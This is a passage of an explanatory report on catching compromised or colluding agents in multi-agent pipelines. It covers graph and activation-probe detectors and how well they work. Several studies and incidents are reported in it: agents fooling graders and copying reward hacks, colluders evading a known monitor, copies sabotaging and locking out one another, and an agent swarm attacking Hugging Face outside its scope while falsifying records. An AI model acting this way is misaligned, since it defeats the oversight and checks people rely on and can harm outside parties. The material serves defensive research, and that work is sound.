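One reason is that the agents usually have the same job. Zhou and colleagues gave all the agents in a debate the same role, so an honest agent's reply should resemble the others. In the shop, the planner writes task lists and the tester writes reports, so an honest member can differ from the other four on every run. Wang and colleagues tested G-Safeguard on agents with different roles, and it identified attackers with over 80% accuracy. That is encouraging, although the agents were still answering multiple-choice questions.

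Planted attackers may also have a recognizable style. Zhou and colleagues told theirs to be persuasive and to use authoritative language. The phrases XG-Guard highlighted in one attack included "should be accepted as accurate", which sounds like an agent trying hard to convince the others. A detector could do well by recognizing this style, but fail when a coder hands over a file with a back door in it without trying to persuade anyone.

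BlindGuard and XG-Guard also relied on knowing the number of bad agents, which an operator wouldn't know. Every test had exactly three, and the system flagged the three agents with the highest scores. If the shop used this rule on a normal run, it would isolate three of its five honest members. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it measures only how well the scores rank the agents. The shop needs a threshold that usually flags nobody, and it would have to measure the false-alarm rate on its own runs.

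Comparisons between papers are also unreliable. Pan and colleagues tested XG-Guard on a set of memory attacks called PoisonRAG, and the average attack success rate across four network shapes was about 4%. The rate was 39% when Shi and colleagues tested XG-Guard on memory attacks based on PoisonRAG, also across four network shapes. Without any defence, the rates were 22% and 51% respectively, so the two tests can't have been equally hard. SAIGuard's 3% in the second test is impressive, but XG-Guard wouldn't necessarily let through more than ten times as many attacks in the shop.

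*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how much scores like these depend on the test data. The benchmark covers 72 detection methods, including adapted versions of GUARDIAN and G-Safeguard. Some methods examine a system's configuration before it runs, and others a partial or complete record of a run. The complete records include 376 runs from SWE-Gym, a set of software tasks, and 660 from tau-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. These runs have no planted attacker, and the aim is to recognize ordinary failures.

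On the complete records, the methods' AUROC ranged from 0.32 to 0.85 for SWE-Gym and from 0.49 to 0.67 for tau-bench. These scores are much lower than most in the attack studies, which suggests that a method's success with planted attackers may not carry over to natural failures. The scores don't measure how well the methods would detect a bad member, because the failures were not attacks and the graphs connected steps in a run rather than members.

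Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the graphs contained information beyond run length. On SWE-Gym, adding information about how steps depended on one another seemed to raise AUROC by 0.147, but the gain vanished (−0.005) under a more flexible adjustment for run length. On tau-bench, a small gain of about 0.045 remained under both adjustments. The shop should therefore compare any graph-based detector with simple measures such as the number and length of messages.

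Planted faults can leave traces of how researchers made them. Zhao and colleagues edited records of real runs so that an agent appeared to rely on outdated information or to act without information it needed. In one version, a simple rule could identify every edited step from a mark the editing left. A second version removed that mark, but the researchers couldn't establish that it was free of other problems. They decided that neither version should count as evidence about which detectors work. The attack tests for the six designs weren't held to this standard, and their results might look less impressive if they had been.

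Debates with fixed rounds also simplify timing, because every agent replies before the detector builds its graph. In a working pipeline, the coder may send three drafts while the tester is still checking the first. A graph built at that moment mixes old and new messages, and an honest tester can look inconsistent with the other agents because it is replying to an outdated draft. In the experiments reported with AcMAS, a detector that reads models' internal activations, the F1 of graph-based methods fell to 0.38 when agents ran asynchronously, without waiting for one another.

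An F1 of 0.38 is poor. A detector that caught 60% of the bad members would have that score if about 72% of its alarms were false. Flagging every agent in a group where three of eight are bad gives an F1 of 0.55, though the share of bad agents may have been different in the asynchronous test. The shop's members don't work in fixed rounds either, so this result is probably more relevant to the shop than the near-perfect scores from debates.

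### What an unusual member tells the operator

An anomaly score measures how much a member differs from the others, and honest members can differ for good reasons. If the tester finds a serious security hole, its report may look like nothing else in the conversation. In Anthropic's experiment with groups of four, a detector that isolated the one agent raising an important fact would probably have made the group's decision worse.

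The shop could reduce this problem by comparing each member with its own past work. A security report would then look less strange if the tester had written similar ones before. But this requires many normal runs, and normal behavior can change suddenly. Pan and colleagues warn that providers may update a model without notice, which could make a detector unstable. A new kind of task could do the same. After either change, the shop would have to collect new runs and reset the threshold.

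A bad member may also write ordinary messages. "All tests passed" gets the same vector whether or not the tester ran the tests, so no detector can tell from that message alone whether they were run. The coder can also write an otherwise accurate summary of a change that doesn't mention the back door it adds. If members exchange files as well as messages, as in *AgentMesh*, the graph needs to include the files. Even then, a vector for an entire program may barely change when someone adds one harmful line.

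Another weakness of detectors trained on normal runs is that someone has to decide which runs are normal. If the coder had altered weights or a bad goal from the start, its behavior would be part of the training data. Comparing the members with one another may not help either if all five run on the same bad model. This method is better at catching a member that changes suddenly, for example after reading an attacker's web page, or one bad member among several that do the same job.

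An anomaly may be real and still point to the wrong member, even if no corrupted router has changed the messages. If the reviewer believes a false claim from the coder and repeats it more forcefully, the reviewer may get the higher anomaly score. Distinguishing the source from the members it misled requires other methods.

The shop can still use an anomaly score if a false alarm causes only a short delay. Embedding a message and running a small network should take much less compute than having a large model read every conversation in full. If the score is high, a central checker could compare the member's messages with its files and tool calls while the deployer waits for the result. A low score shouldn't exempt the coder's work from review, since a carefully written back door may leave nothing unusual in the traffic.

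## Can a model's internal activations reveal what its messages hide?

A compromised or misaligned coding model can write a message that looks ordinary, but an operator who runs the model can record some of the internal activations that produced it.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations (5,120 per token in Qwen3-32B). Each layer calculates its activations from those of the layer before, and the model uses the last layer's to choose its next token. Patterns across many activations can correspond to something recognizable, such as whether the model treats a claim as true, although nobody assigns meanings to the individual numbers. A token's activations also depend on the text before it, so those at the end of a message roughly summarize everything the model has received and generated so far.

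### How to train a probe

To train an activation probe, researchers run a model on two kinds of examples, such as members that lied and members that were honest. They record the activations at the same point each time, often the last token of a message at a middle layer. A standard method called logistic regression then finds a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for the liars and low for the honest members. For a new message with activations *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, the probe's score is

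score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ.

The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far the new activations lie along it. Computing the score takes one multiplication per activation value, which is far less computation than running the model.

A probe learns whatever distinguishes the two sets of examples. If every lying member had longer instructions than the honest ones, the probe might learn to recognize long instructions. Testing it on more examples of the same kind wouldn't expose the mistake.

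### Measuring the distance from normal

A detector can also learn what normal activations look like and flag anything too different. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, call their version AcMAS. It records the final-layer activations at the last token of each response in a set of normal runs. It then divides each list of activations by its length as a vector, so that only its direction matters, and averages the results. For a new response with activations *h*, the score is

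divergence = 1 − cosine similarity between *h* and the normal average.

AcMAS flags the member if the divergence exceeds a threshold, usually 0.12.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the normal runs gave (4, 3) and (6, 8). Dividing by their lengths, 5 and 10, gives (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), with an average of (0.7, 0.7). AcMAS would score three new responses like this:

| Response | Activations | Cosine similarity | Divergence | Flagged? |
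|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's ordinary review | (2, 1) | 0.95 | 0.05 | No |
| Coder's reply after following planted text | (1, 7) | 0.80 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Tester's honest report of a serious security hole | (7, 1) | 0.80 | 0.20 | Yes |

The coder's and tester's activations differ from normal in opposite directions but by the same amount, so AcMAS can detect only that both are unusual. A probe could tell them apart if it had been trained on similar cases.

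Xu and colleagues tested AcMAS on misleading prompts, false tool outputs and false memories. Much of the planted text resembled ordinary material. In one example, three members work out which country the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born in. Tolkien was born in what is now South Africa, but a false memory leads one member to report that he was born in England, and the next member repeats the error. Nothing about the false report looks hostile.

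AcMAS had an average F1 of 0.94 in synchronous runs, where members take turns in fixed rounds, and 0.93 in asynchronous runs. G-Safeguard, a graph-based detector, averaged about 0.72 in synchronous runs and 0.43 in asynchronous runs. The asynchronous average for G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, another graph-based detector, was 0.38. AcMAS scores each member separately and doesn't need fixed rounds. It also worked in groups of up to 80 members, and each check took about 3 milliseconds.

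After an alarm, AcMAS shifts the member's activations toward the normal average and has the model answer again. In a test with multi-step questions, groups under attack gave exactly the right answer 61.9% of the time with this correction, compared with 62.1% without an attack. The recovery is surprisingly complete, since shifting the activations leaves the false memory in place. When G-Safeguard instead isolated suspects whose work the others needed, the rate was 35.5%.

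The false-alarm rate was 4% to 7%. If 1 response in 1,000 were bad, only about 2% of the alarms from a detector with 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would be real. Xu and colleagues also chose the threshold using labelled attacks, which the shop wouldn't have.

A change of task can make AcMAS temporarily useless. When Xu and colleagues applied a normal average computed from commonsense questions to an assistant that uses tools, AcMAS flagged every honest member. After they added 300 normal records from the new task, the false-alarm rate fell to 7%. They suggest that 50 to 100 records would be enough to start a new average.

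### Combining scores when nobody knows who is guilty

When members collude, meaning they coordinate for an aim the operator did not approve, each may look only slightly suspicious. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) introduces HELIOS, a framework for combining the members' scores, and NARCBench, a benchmark for testing the results.

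In NARCBench's main task, a committee of four models chooses between two options, such as which of two patients should receive a liver. In half the runs, two members have secret instructions to support the worse option and agree on a plan in private before the debate. Rose and colleagues generated 50 such runs and kept the 36 in which the pair clearly colluded. They trained a probe to distinguish the colluders from the honest members of the same committees.

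HELIOS uses likelihood ratios, which compare how well two explanations fit the same evidence. Suppose honest members' probe scores average 0 and bad members' average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A bad member is 7.4 times as likely as an honest one to score 2, so that score's likelihood ratio is 7.4. For a score of 0, the ratio is 1/7.4, or about 0.14. If the scores are independent, the ratio for a suspected group is the product of its members' ratios.

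The operator doesn't know which group to suspect, so the detector tests every possible group of two or more members, or 11 groups in a committee of four. It can then use the largest ratio among these groups (a generalized likelihood-ratio test) or average the ratios. Under certain assumptions, using the largest ratio reduces to one of two simple rules. Peak Suspicion uses the highest score in the committee. Deception Split, designed for two colluders among four members, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.

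| Members' scores | Largest ratio for a group of two or more | Largest ratio if one member can be a group | Peak Suspicion | Deception Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 55 | 55 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 3, 0, 0, 0 | 7.4 | 55 | 3 | 1.5 |

Deception Split ranks the first committee as more suspicious, and Peak Suspicion ranks the second as more suspicious. Which rule is better depends on how many members are bad and how much each one's score rises. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is most powerful in every case, and they doubt that one exists. The table also shows how much a lone bad member can benefit from a detector designed only for groups. Rose and colleagues define collusion as involving at least two members, so a lone bad member doesn't count as a colluding group in their framework.

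A similar choice arises in combining a detector's scores over a run. Taking the highest score works better for catching a member that misbehaves rarely but obviously, while averaging works better for one that misbehaves slightly in every round.

A detector can also multiply likelihood ratios from round to round and raise an alarm when the product reaches 100. If every member is honest, the expected value of the product stays at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, even if the operator checks after every round. This guarantee requires an accurate model of honest members' scores, and it no longer strictly holds when the detector picks the most suspicious group each time. Rose and colleagues left large-scale testing of this approach for later.

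### Do the probes work on new tasks?

Rose and colleagues trained probes on the committee debates and applied them to other tasks without retraining. In a blackjack game, one member counted cards and signalled the count to a partner through casual conversation, using a code the two had just invented. The best detection method for each of four models had an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00. Monitors that read the conversation did much worse. A Qwen model flagged 1 of 20 games with collusion, while Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 20 and also all 20 games without it.

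Sonnet made no mistakes when given a description of the threat and examples of similar signalling. With examples from the committee debates, which are closer to the probes' training data, it caught 11 of the 20 guilty games with no false alarms. The probes' main advantage was that nobody had to specify in advance what kind of signal to look for.

They were less reliable on six other tasks, including code review, stock recommendations and news reporting. In one task, which closely resembles the shop's pipeline, a code writer and a test writer conspire to hide a vulnerability, and an honest reviewer and deployer try to catch it.

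| Model | Best AUROC, blackjack | Best AUROC, the other tasks together | AUROC of the five methods, software pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.28 to 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.84 to 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.28 to 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.76 to 0.98 |

The software results come from at most six guilty runs per model, so they are very uncertain. The wide ranges are still a concern, because an operator wouldn't know in advance which method to choose. Even with Llama, the best method across the other tasks caught only 38% of guilty runs at a 1% false-alarm rate.

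The colluders in all of these tests had been told to collude, but Rose and colleagues also tried the probes on two members that had not. The members judged each other's work, but a software bug prevented them from exchanging enough of it to check properly. The researchers counted at least one member's behavior as collusion in 229 of 480 rounds. The best method had an AUROC of 0.73, another had 0.64, and the other three did no better than chance. Some of the 229 cases may have been poor judgment, since members stated their reasons for colluding in only 2 of them.

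The evidence for even partial transfer is therefore weak. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested their own probe on published conversations from the same kind of experiment, and it had an AUROC of 0.50. A simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.89, because the members colluded openly.

### Detecting the instruction instead of the decision

Mohsin and Rahman argue for a simpler explanation of the near-perfect results. In earlier tests, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest member had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction, whether or not the member followed it. AcMAS has a similar problem because, in the sample prompts for its memory attacks, only the attackers' prompt includes an instruction to convince the other members of their answer.

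To separate the instruction from the decision, Mohsin and Rahman added refusers, members that had the same secret orders and private invitation as the colluders, plus a note saying that they had decided not to take part. Other honest members also had private channels but used them for legitimate work, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting secrecy. The benchmark has 2,500 committee runs, with three to eight members in each committee, and 1,476 code-review runs.

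A probe trained the same way as NARCBench's couldn't distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS's detection step because its code wasn't public. The rebuilt version flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers, but only 19% of members with no special instructions.

They then trained a stronger probe that had refusers among its honest examples, and it separated colluders from refusers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. Next, the researchers ran the same messages through the model again without the instruction, the refusal note or the private conversation, so colluders and refusers differed only in what they had written in public. The AUROC fell to 0.61, though some of the fall may have come from giving the probe unfamiliar inputs. On code review and with two other models, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.80, so the instruction probably accounts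 for most of the signal but not all of it.

Another comparison supports this explanation. In some runs, the colluders received the instruction but made no private deal and didn't vote for the chosen option. The stronger probe still flagged 59% of these runs, compared with 90% when the colluders acted and 5% when members refused.

The timing of a test can also inflate its results. Mohsin and Rahman counted collusion as successful only if every colluder voted for the chosen option. A rule that looked for such a vote had an AUROC of 0.990 on successful collusion after the vote, but caught nothing before it. The scores of two language models that read the conversation fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when they had to judge before the vote. NARCBench also scores its committee runs after the vote, but an operator who wants to prevent harm needs the alarm before then.

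A probe's advantage over monitors that read text can also be misleading. Mohsin and Rahman labelled the position each public message took and trained a classifier on those labels. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the classifier caught 5% of collusion attempts, while the stronger probe caught 86%. But in 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote. Much of the gap therefore comes from evidence that was never in the public conversation, and it doesn't show that the probe is better at judging the same evidence.

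### What survived the critique

Mohsin and Rahman looked for the decision itself by giving members the secret instruction and telling them that joining was their own choice. Over 1,800 joined and 560 refused. A probe trained to tell these two groups apart can't separate them by detecting the instruction, because both groups received it. This decision probe had an AUROC of 0.73 on the earlier colluders and refusers with the instruction removed.

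They also put the goal in the model's weights by fine-tuning one version on colluders' replies, without the instruction. They fine-tuned another version on honest members' replies. In a pilot, the first version voted for the chosen option 96% of the time and the second never did. The stronger probe separated members running the two versions with an AUROC of 0.995, although no prompt mentioned collusion. It reached 0.991 on messages written before any colluder had argued for the option in public.

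| Test | Stronger probe | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders or refusers, instruction present | AUROC 1.00 | AUROC 0.93 |
| Colluders or refusers, instruction removed | AUROC 0.61 | AUROC 0.73 |
| Members free to choose: joined or refused | AUROC 0.86 | AUROC 0.98 |
| Goal in the weights or honest fine-tuning | AUROC 0.995 | AUROC 0.93 |
| Attempts caught before the vote at 1% false alarms | 86% | 45% |

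The 0.995 result overstates how useful the probe would be in practice. With the threshold set on ordinary runs, the stronger probe flagged every run with the trained-in goal, but also 21% of the runs with honest fine-tuning. The decision probe flagged none of the honest fine-tuning runs but caught only 14% of those with the trained-in goal. An operator would have to reset the threshold for the new model. The test also used only ten scenarios, and the probe may have responded to traces of the colluders' writing style left in the weights.

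The decision probe caught 45% of attempts only after the researchers trained it on more kinds of honest members. Training it on more examples of members that joined didn't improve it. Its worst false alarms came from members that cooperated honestly in private. If 1 run in 1,000 were bad, about 4% of its alarms would be real.

Mohsin and Rahman conclude that the probes mostly detect a harmful goal that the member holds and hasn't refused. They call this an interpretation, but another experiment supports it. When they removed the probe's direction from colluders' activations, the share of successful attempts fell from 41% to 26%, while removing a random direction had no such effect.

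A probe that detects instructions can still be useful to the shop, because the operator doesn't know that the coder has new orders if a web page hijacks it. In the committee tests, an alarm based on the stronger probe caught 93% of attempts during the discussion, usually in the round when the instruction arrived, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. The shop could respond to an alarm by searching the coder's recent inputs for planted text. The alarm wouldn't prove that the coder is doing harm, because the coder may have read the planted text and ignored it. The refusers in the experiment had a note recording their refusal, which an honest coder who ignored planted text wouldn't have.

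### What applies to one bad member

Most of these AUROCs compare individual members, so they are more directly relevant to a single bad member than NARCBench's group scores are. The AUROC of 0.995 is the most relevant to a coder with altered weights or a goal learned in training. But that model had learned from colluders to work with partners to promote an option, and a coder working alone might produce a different activation pattern. The AUROC of 0.73 is relevant to a member deciding whether to follow a harmful instruction. It suggests that activations contain some information about the decision, but not enough to identify a bad member reliably.

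The 45% recall probably overstates how often the decision probe would catch a lone bad member. Recall is measured per run, and the detector flags a run if any one member's score is high enough. If it caught each bad member 26% of the time, it would catch at least one of two in 45% of runs, assuming their scores were independent. Mohsin and Rahman allow groups of one in their benchmark and call a lone colluder the hardest case, but they report recall only for groups of two to seven, where the stronger probe caught 82% to 95% of attempts.

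Mohsin and Rahman also ran 300 episodes in which members with the secret instruction believed that nobody else had it. Probes on deeper layers flagged almost all of these members, so Mohsin and Rahman chose middle layers to detect collusion rather than deception by one member. The shop might prefer the deeper layers, but it would first need to measure how often probes there flag honest members that have merely seen a bad instruction.

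A member could also try to avoid detection. When Mohsin and Rahman told members about the monitor, its recall fell from 87% to 71%, and when colluders were also told to evade the monitor, recall fell to 55%. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. Mohsin and Rahman didn't test models trained to defeat a probe.

### Who can read the activations?

These methods all require recording activations while the model runs. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, developers can do this for their own models, and so can anyone running an open-weight model, whose weights can be downloaded. A supplier that offers a model only through an online service normally returns text and tool calls but not activations. If the shop rents all five members this way, it can't use AcMAS or train its own probes.

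The shop could run its most sensitive agents itself. Xu and colleagues point out that companies already keep some private or simple tasks on local models and send harder ones to outside services. AcMAS could then monitor the local agents, using a separate average of normal activations for each underlying model, though Xu and colleagues haven't tested it on a pipeline that mixes models. If the shop ran its deployer locally but not its coder, AcMAS could cover the deployer, which holds the live credentials, but not the coder, which is the most exposed to planted text.

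The supplier could also run the probes, as OpenAI does on its own models, but it can read activations only from the models it hosts. If the shop chooses a reviewer from another developer to avoid shared faults, no single supplier can compare the coder's activations with the reviewer's. Each supplier could send the shop a score, but the shop would have no way to check how the supplier calculated it.

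## Can checkers come to side with the model they watch?

An operator who can't read the models' activations depends on what the models report about one another. Those reports are of little use if the reviewer has started to help the coder. Collusion can turn one bad model into several, and it can begin without any agreement between them.

The most obvious way is by agreement, as when the coder tells the reviewer about a back door and the reviewer agrees to approve it. Members can also coordinate without communicating because they share an incentive. If the shop rates both the coder and the reviewer by how many changes reach the website, the coder does better by writing code quickly and the reviewer does better by approving it. Finally, members can imitate one another. If the tester sees that the coder passed a check by cheating, it may cheat on its own work too.

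Each route undermines a system built to catch one bad member. An agreed plan makes the evidence unreliable. In a ring of three members that test one another, two that cooperate can always make the honest one look guilty, and Yang and colleagues warn that agreement between covertly coordinating members isn't independent evidence. Silent coordination has no instigator to remove. If the shop replaces the coder but keeps the same ratings, the new coder has the same incentive. Imitation starts with one bad member, but the number can exceed the limit the operator planned for before anyone identifies the source.

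### Fixing prices with and without a private channel

Anthropic tested the first two routes in a pricing game. Three to eight agents bought the same product at a wholesale price of 10 and resold it, each trying to maximize its own profit. In standard theory, sellers in such a game undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the group had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

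Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed them.

Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices alone don't prove it, because competing sellers with identical costs would also end up at the same price, just above 10. A price well above 10 would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic's description of the game doesn't include the final prices or the number of runs. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites older simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which simple learning programs charged more than the competitive price without communicating.

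Idowu and colleagues also note that collusion is easier in human markets when a small group meets repeatedly, its members can observe and punish one another, they all gain from cooperating, and outside monitoring is weak. The shop's five members work together on every run and may share a log, so some of these conditions hold. However, a member that starts each run with an empty memory can't reward or punish a colleague for its behavior in earlier runs.

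Copies of the same model don't always side with each other, either. In another experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a model to translate one program into three different languages, without telling them about each other. The copies soon sabotaged one another's work, and some locked the others out. In most runs with two older models, the conflict ended by force or never ended, while 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. A reviewer whose task conflicts with the coder's may therefore keep opposing the coder even if both run on the same model.

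### Cheating that spreads by example

The best evidence on imitation comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The study consists of 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it took part in.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code or reporting the faulty test, or cheat by writing code to give the wrong answer that the test expected. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions, which marked code as accepted if it passed the tests.

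The table gives results from several experiments with one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agents could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, plus a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, plus a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalized the cheater | 68% |
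| A cheat that a reviewer model had judged, and almost always rejected | 34% |

The contrast between 94% and 4% may exaggerate the effect of seeing a cheat, because those agents were in live teams and the teams in which nobody cheated may have had problems that were harder to cheat on. Vaid avoided this problem in other experiments by planting the record. One accepted cheat then raised gpt-5.6-luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The rate for gpt-4.1 rose from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's went from 17% to 58%. On this task, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

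Agents might copy a cheat because its acceptance seems to give permission, or because the cheat shows them a method that works. Vaid found evidence for both. Of the single agents that had nothing to copy but read the sentence about acceptance, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. Showing single agents a working cheat without saying who wrote it also raised the number who cheated from 4 to 12 out of 60.

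Rejecting a cheat didn't reliably stop other agents from copying it. In experiments with automatic labels, most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. In the experiment with a reviewer model, the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. That 34% rate is about the same as the 33% of team agents that cheated before there was anything to copy, so seeing the rejected cheat may have had little effect. Vaid didn't test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

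The habit can carry over to new work. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record both times. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. If the shop's tester had picked up the habit from the coder, restarting the tester would probably remove most of the effect, as long as it didn't open the same record again.

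Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. The record didn't mark any code as accepted. On the first problem, with the honest agents silent, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

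Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejection, as long as they came early. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when no one warned them, 12 did after one warning in the team chat, and 2 did after two. But once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning. A note in the record itself, rather than in the team chat, had almost no effect.

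In these experiments, Vaid usually planted the cheat, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. A swarm of agents at Google DeepMind gives a less controlled example. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent found a flaw in the program that graded mathematical proofs. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques and found fraudulent ones. According to the technology site tbreak, the swarm "solved" its remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers by auditing proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheat.

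### The swarm that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents that were supposed to work alone, but they found a way to communicate. Hundreds of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to a cybersecurity test with tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Agents that got stuck looked for help, and one left a request where others could read it.

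Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, carried out the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) at OpenAI's offices. They counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 agents took part in the attack, most of them to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify cheats, but OpenAI's scorer did neither.

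All three routes to collusion appear in this case. The agents faced the same obstacle and had the same reason to cheat, so their aims aligned before anyone had a plan. They then made plans, divided the work and took assignments from coordinators. More agents joined by imitating their peers. One acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, citing "task impossible, peers doing it". Another stopped over similar doubts, but resumed when a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

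Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. That figure probably overstates how persuasive the group was because, as Anderson points out, agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. About 95% of the participants also ran on a single internal research model, so the incident is weak evidence of how readily different models would join one another. OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication grew out of training in which agents legitimately worked together.

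Some agents refused to take part. One wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical" and stayed out of it, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did so. Some agents treated reporting as outside their task, some saw no way to do it, and some reported problems to the message board instead. In about 7% of the transcripts, the investigators also found agents experimenting on a small scale with falsifying records of their own actions.

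OpenAI's most relevant checkers weren't running during the swarm incident. Anderson writes that OpenAI intentionally disabled monitoring for these tests. OpenAI's technical report confirms that the company deliberately left off the classifiers that normally block risky cyber activity, in order to measure what the models could do. OpenAI says only that the monitors that read a model's reasoning "did not run" on these evaluations. The incident therefore can't show whether such monitors would have caught the agents, missed them or come to side with them.

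Based on later tests, OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But by the time it made that estimate, OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring of this kind of behavior. The agents also tried to fool a transcript reader that didn't exist, so they might have behaved differently if they had known about a real one.

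People missed warnings as well. On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual activity, and the staff who investigated linked it to agents using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI took the service offline after an outage in early July, which also cleared the board, but the leaders handling the outage didn't know what the board was for. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents had built a new board by the next day.

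### Does a checker shield the model it reviews?

The agents in the swarm worked as peers, and nobody had assigned any of them to check the others. That leaves open whether a reviewer in the shop would protect a coder it was supposed to judge.

The result of Vaid's reviewer experiment is reassuring. The reviewer ran on gpt-5.6-luna, the same model as the agents it reviewed. That model usually cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, yet as a reviewer it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, so its role evidently affected its behavior more than the model it shared with the agents. This was an easy test of whether a reviewer would side with the agents, though, because the reviewer had no history with them and, as far as Vaid describes the setup, nothing to gain from approving their work. It also wasn't reading their arguments over many hours, as a central checker would.

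The investigation of the Hugging Face incident found evidence to the contrary. Wijk and colleagues analyzed the transcripts with agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that these analyst agents often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent they were reading about, and worried that the resulting summaries were too charitable. The investigators didn't notice the analyst agents lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed. They also thought that reading the transcripts might have made an analyst agent more inclined to collude.

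This was an impression from a hurried investigation, with no measured rate and no comparison with analysts from another developer. Different prompts reduced some of the problems. The analysts also made other errors, so they may have been careless rather than protective. One of the two sources measured a reviewer that didn't shield anyone, and the other describes analysts that may have been too sympathetic. Neither documents a checker knowingly protecting the model it reviewed. Judges on the INFUSE benchmark were slightly lenient toward their own model family, but a judge can be lenient without intending to protect anyone.

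Anderson leaves open whether misaligned behavior can spread to monitors. If it can, the checkers with the best evidence may also be the most exposed to it. Unlike a critic that sees only a description of each action, a central checker reads every argument the coder makes to its colleagues. The shop can't rule out an agreement between a coder and its reviewer by reading their messages, because research that Idowu and colleagues cite shows that models can hide messages in ordinary text where an overseer cannot detect them.

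### What cartel enforcement suggests

Regulators have long dealt with companies that secretly cooperate. Idowu and colleagues sort the regulators' methods into five groups and propose an equivalent of each for AI agents. The table adapts these proposals to the shop.

| Method | In human markets | In the shop's pipeline | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, or bans from bidding for contracts | Take away a colluding reviewer's permissions, or replace it | A slightly altered copy can return as a new member |
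| Leniency for reporting | The first company to confess escapes the fine | A reviewer that reports the coder's offer keeps its role | False reports, and members that don't recognize their conduct as collusion |
| Monitoring | Statistical checks on prices and bids, followed by audits | Log messages, actions and memory changes, and audit random runs | Members may learn to avoid whatever triggers an audit |
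| Market design | Sealed bids that competitors can't see | Checkers give their verdicts before seeing one another's | The same limits can prevent useful cooperation |
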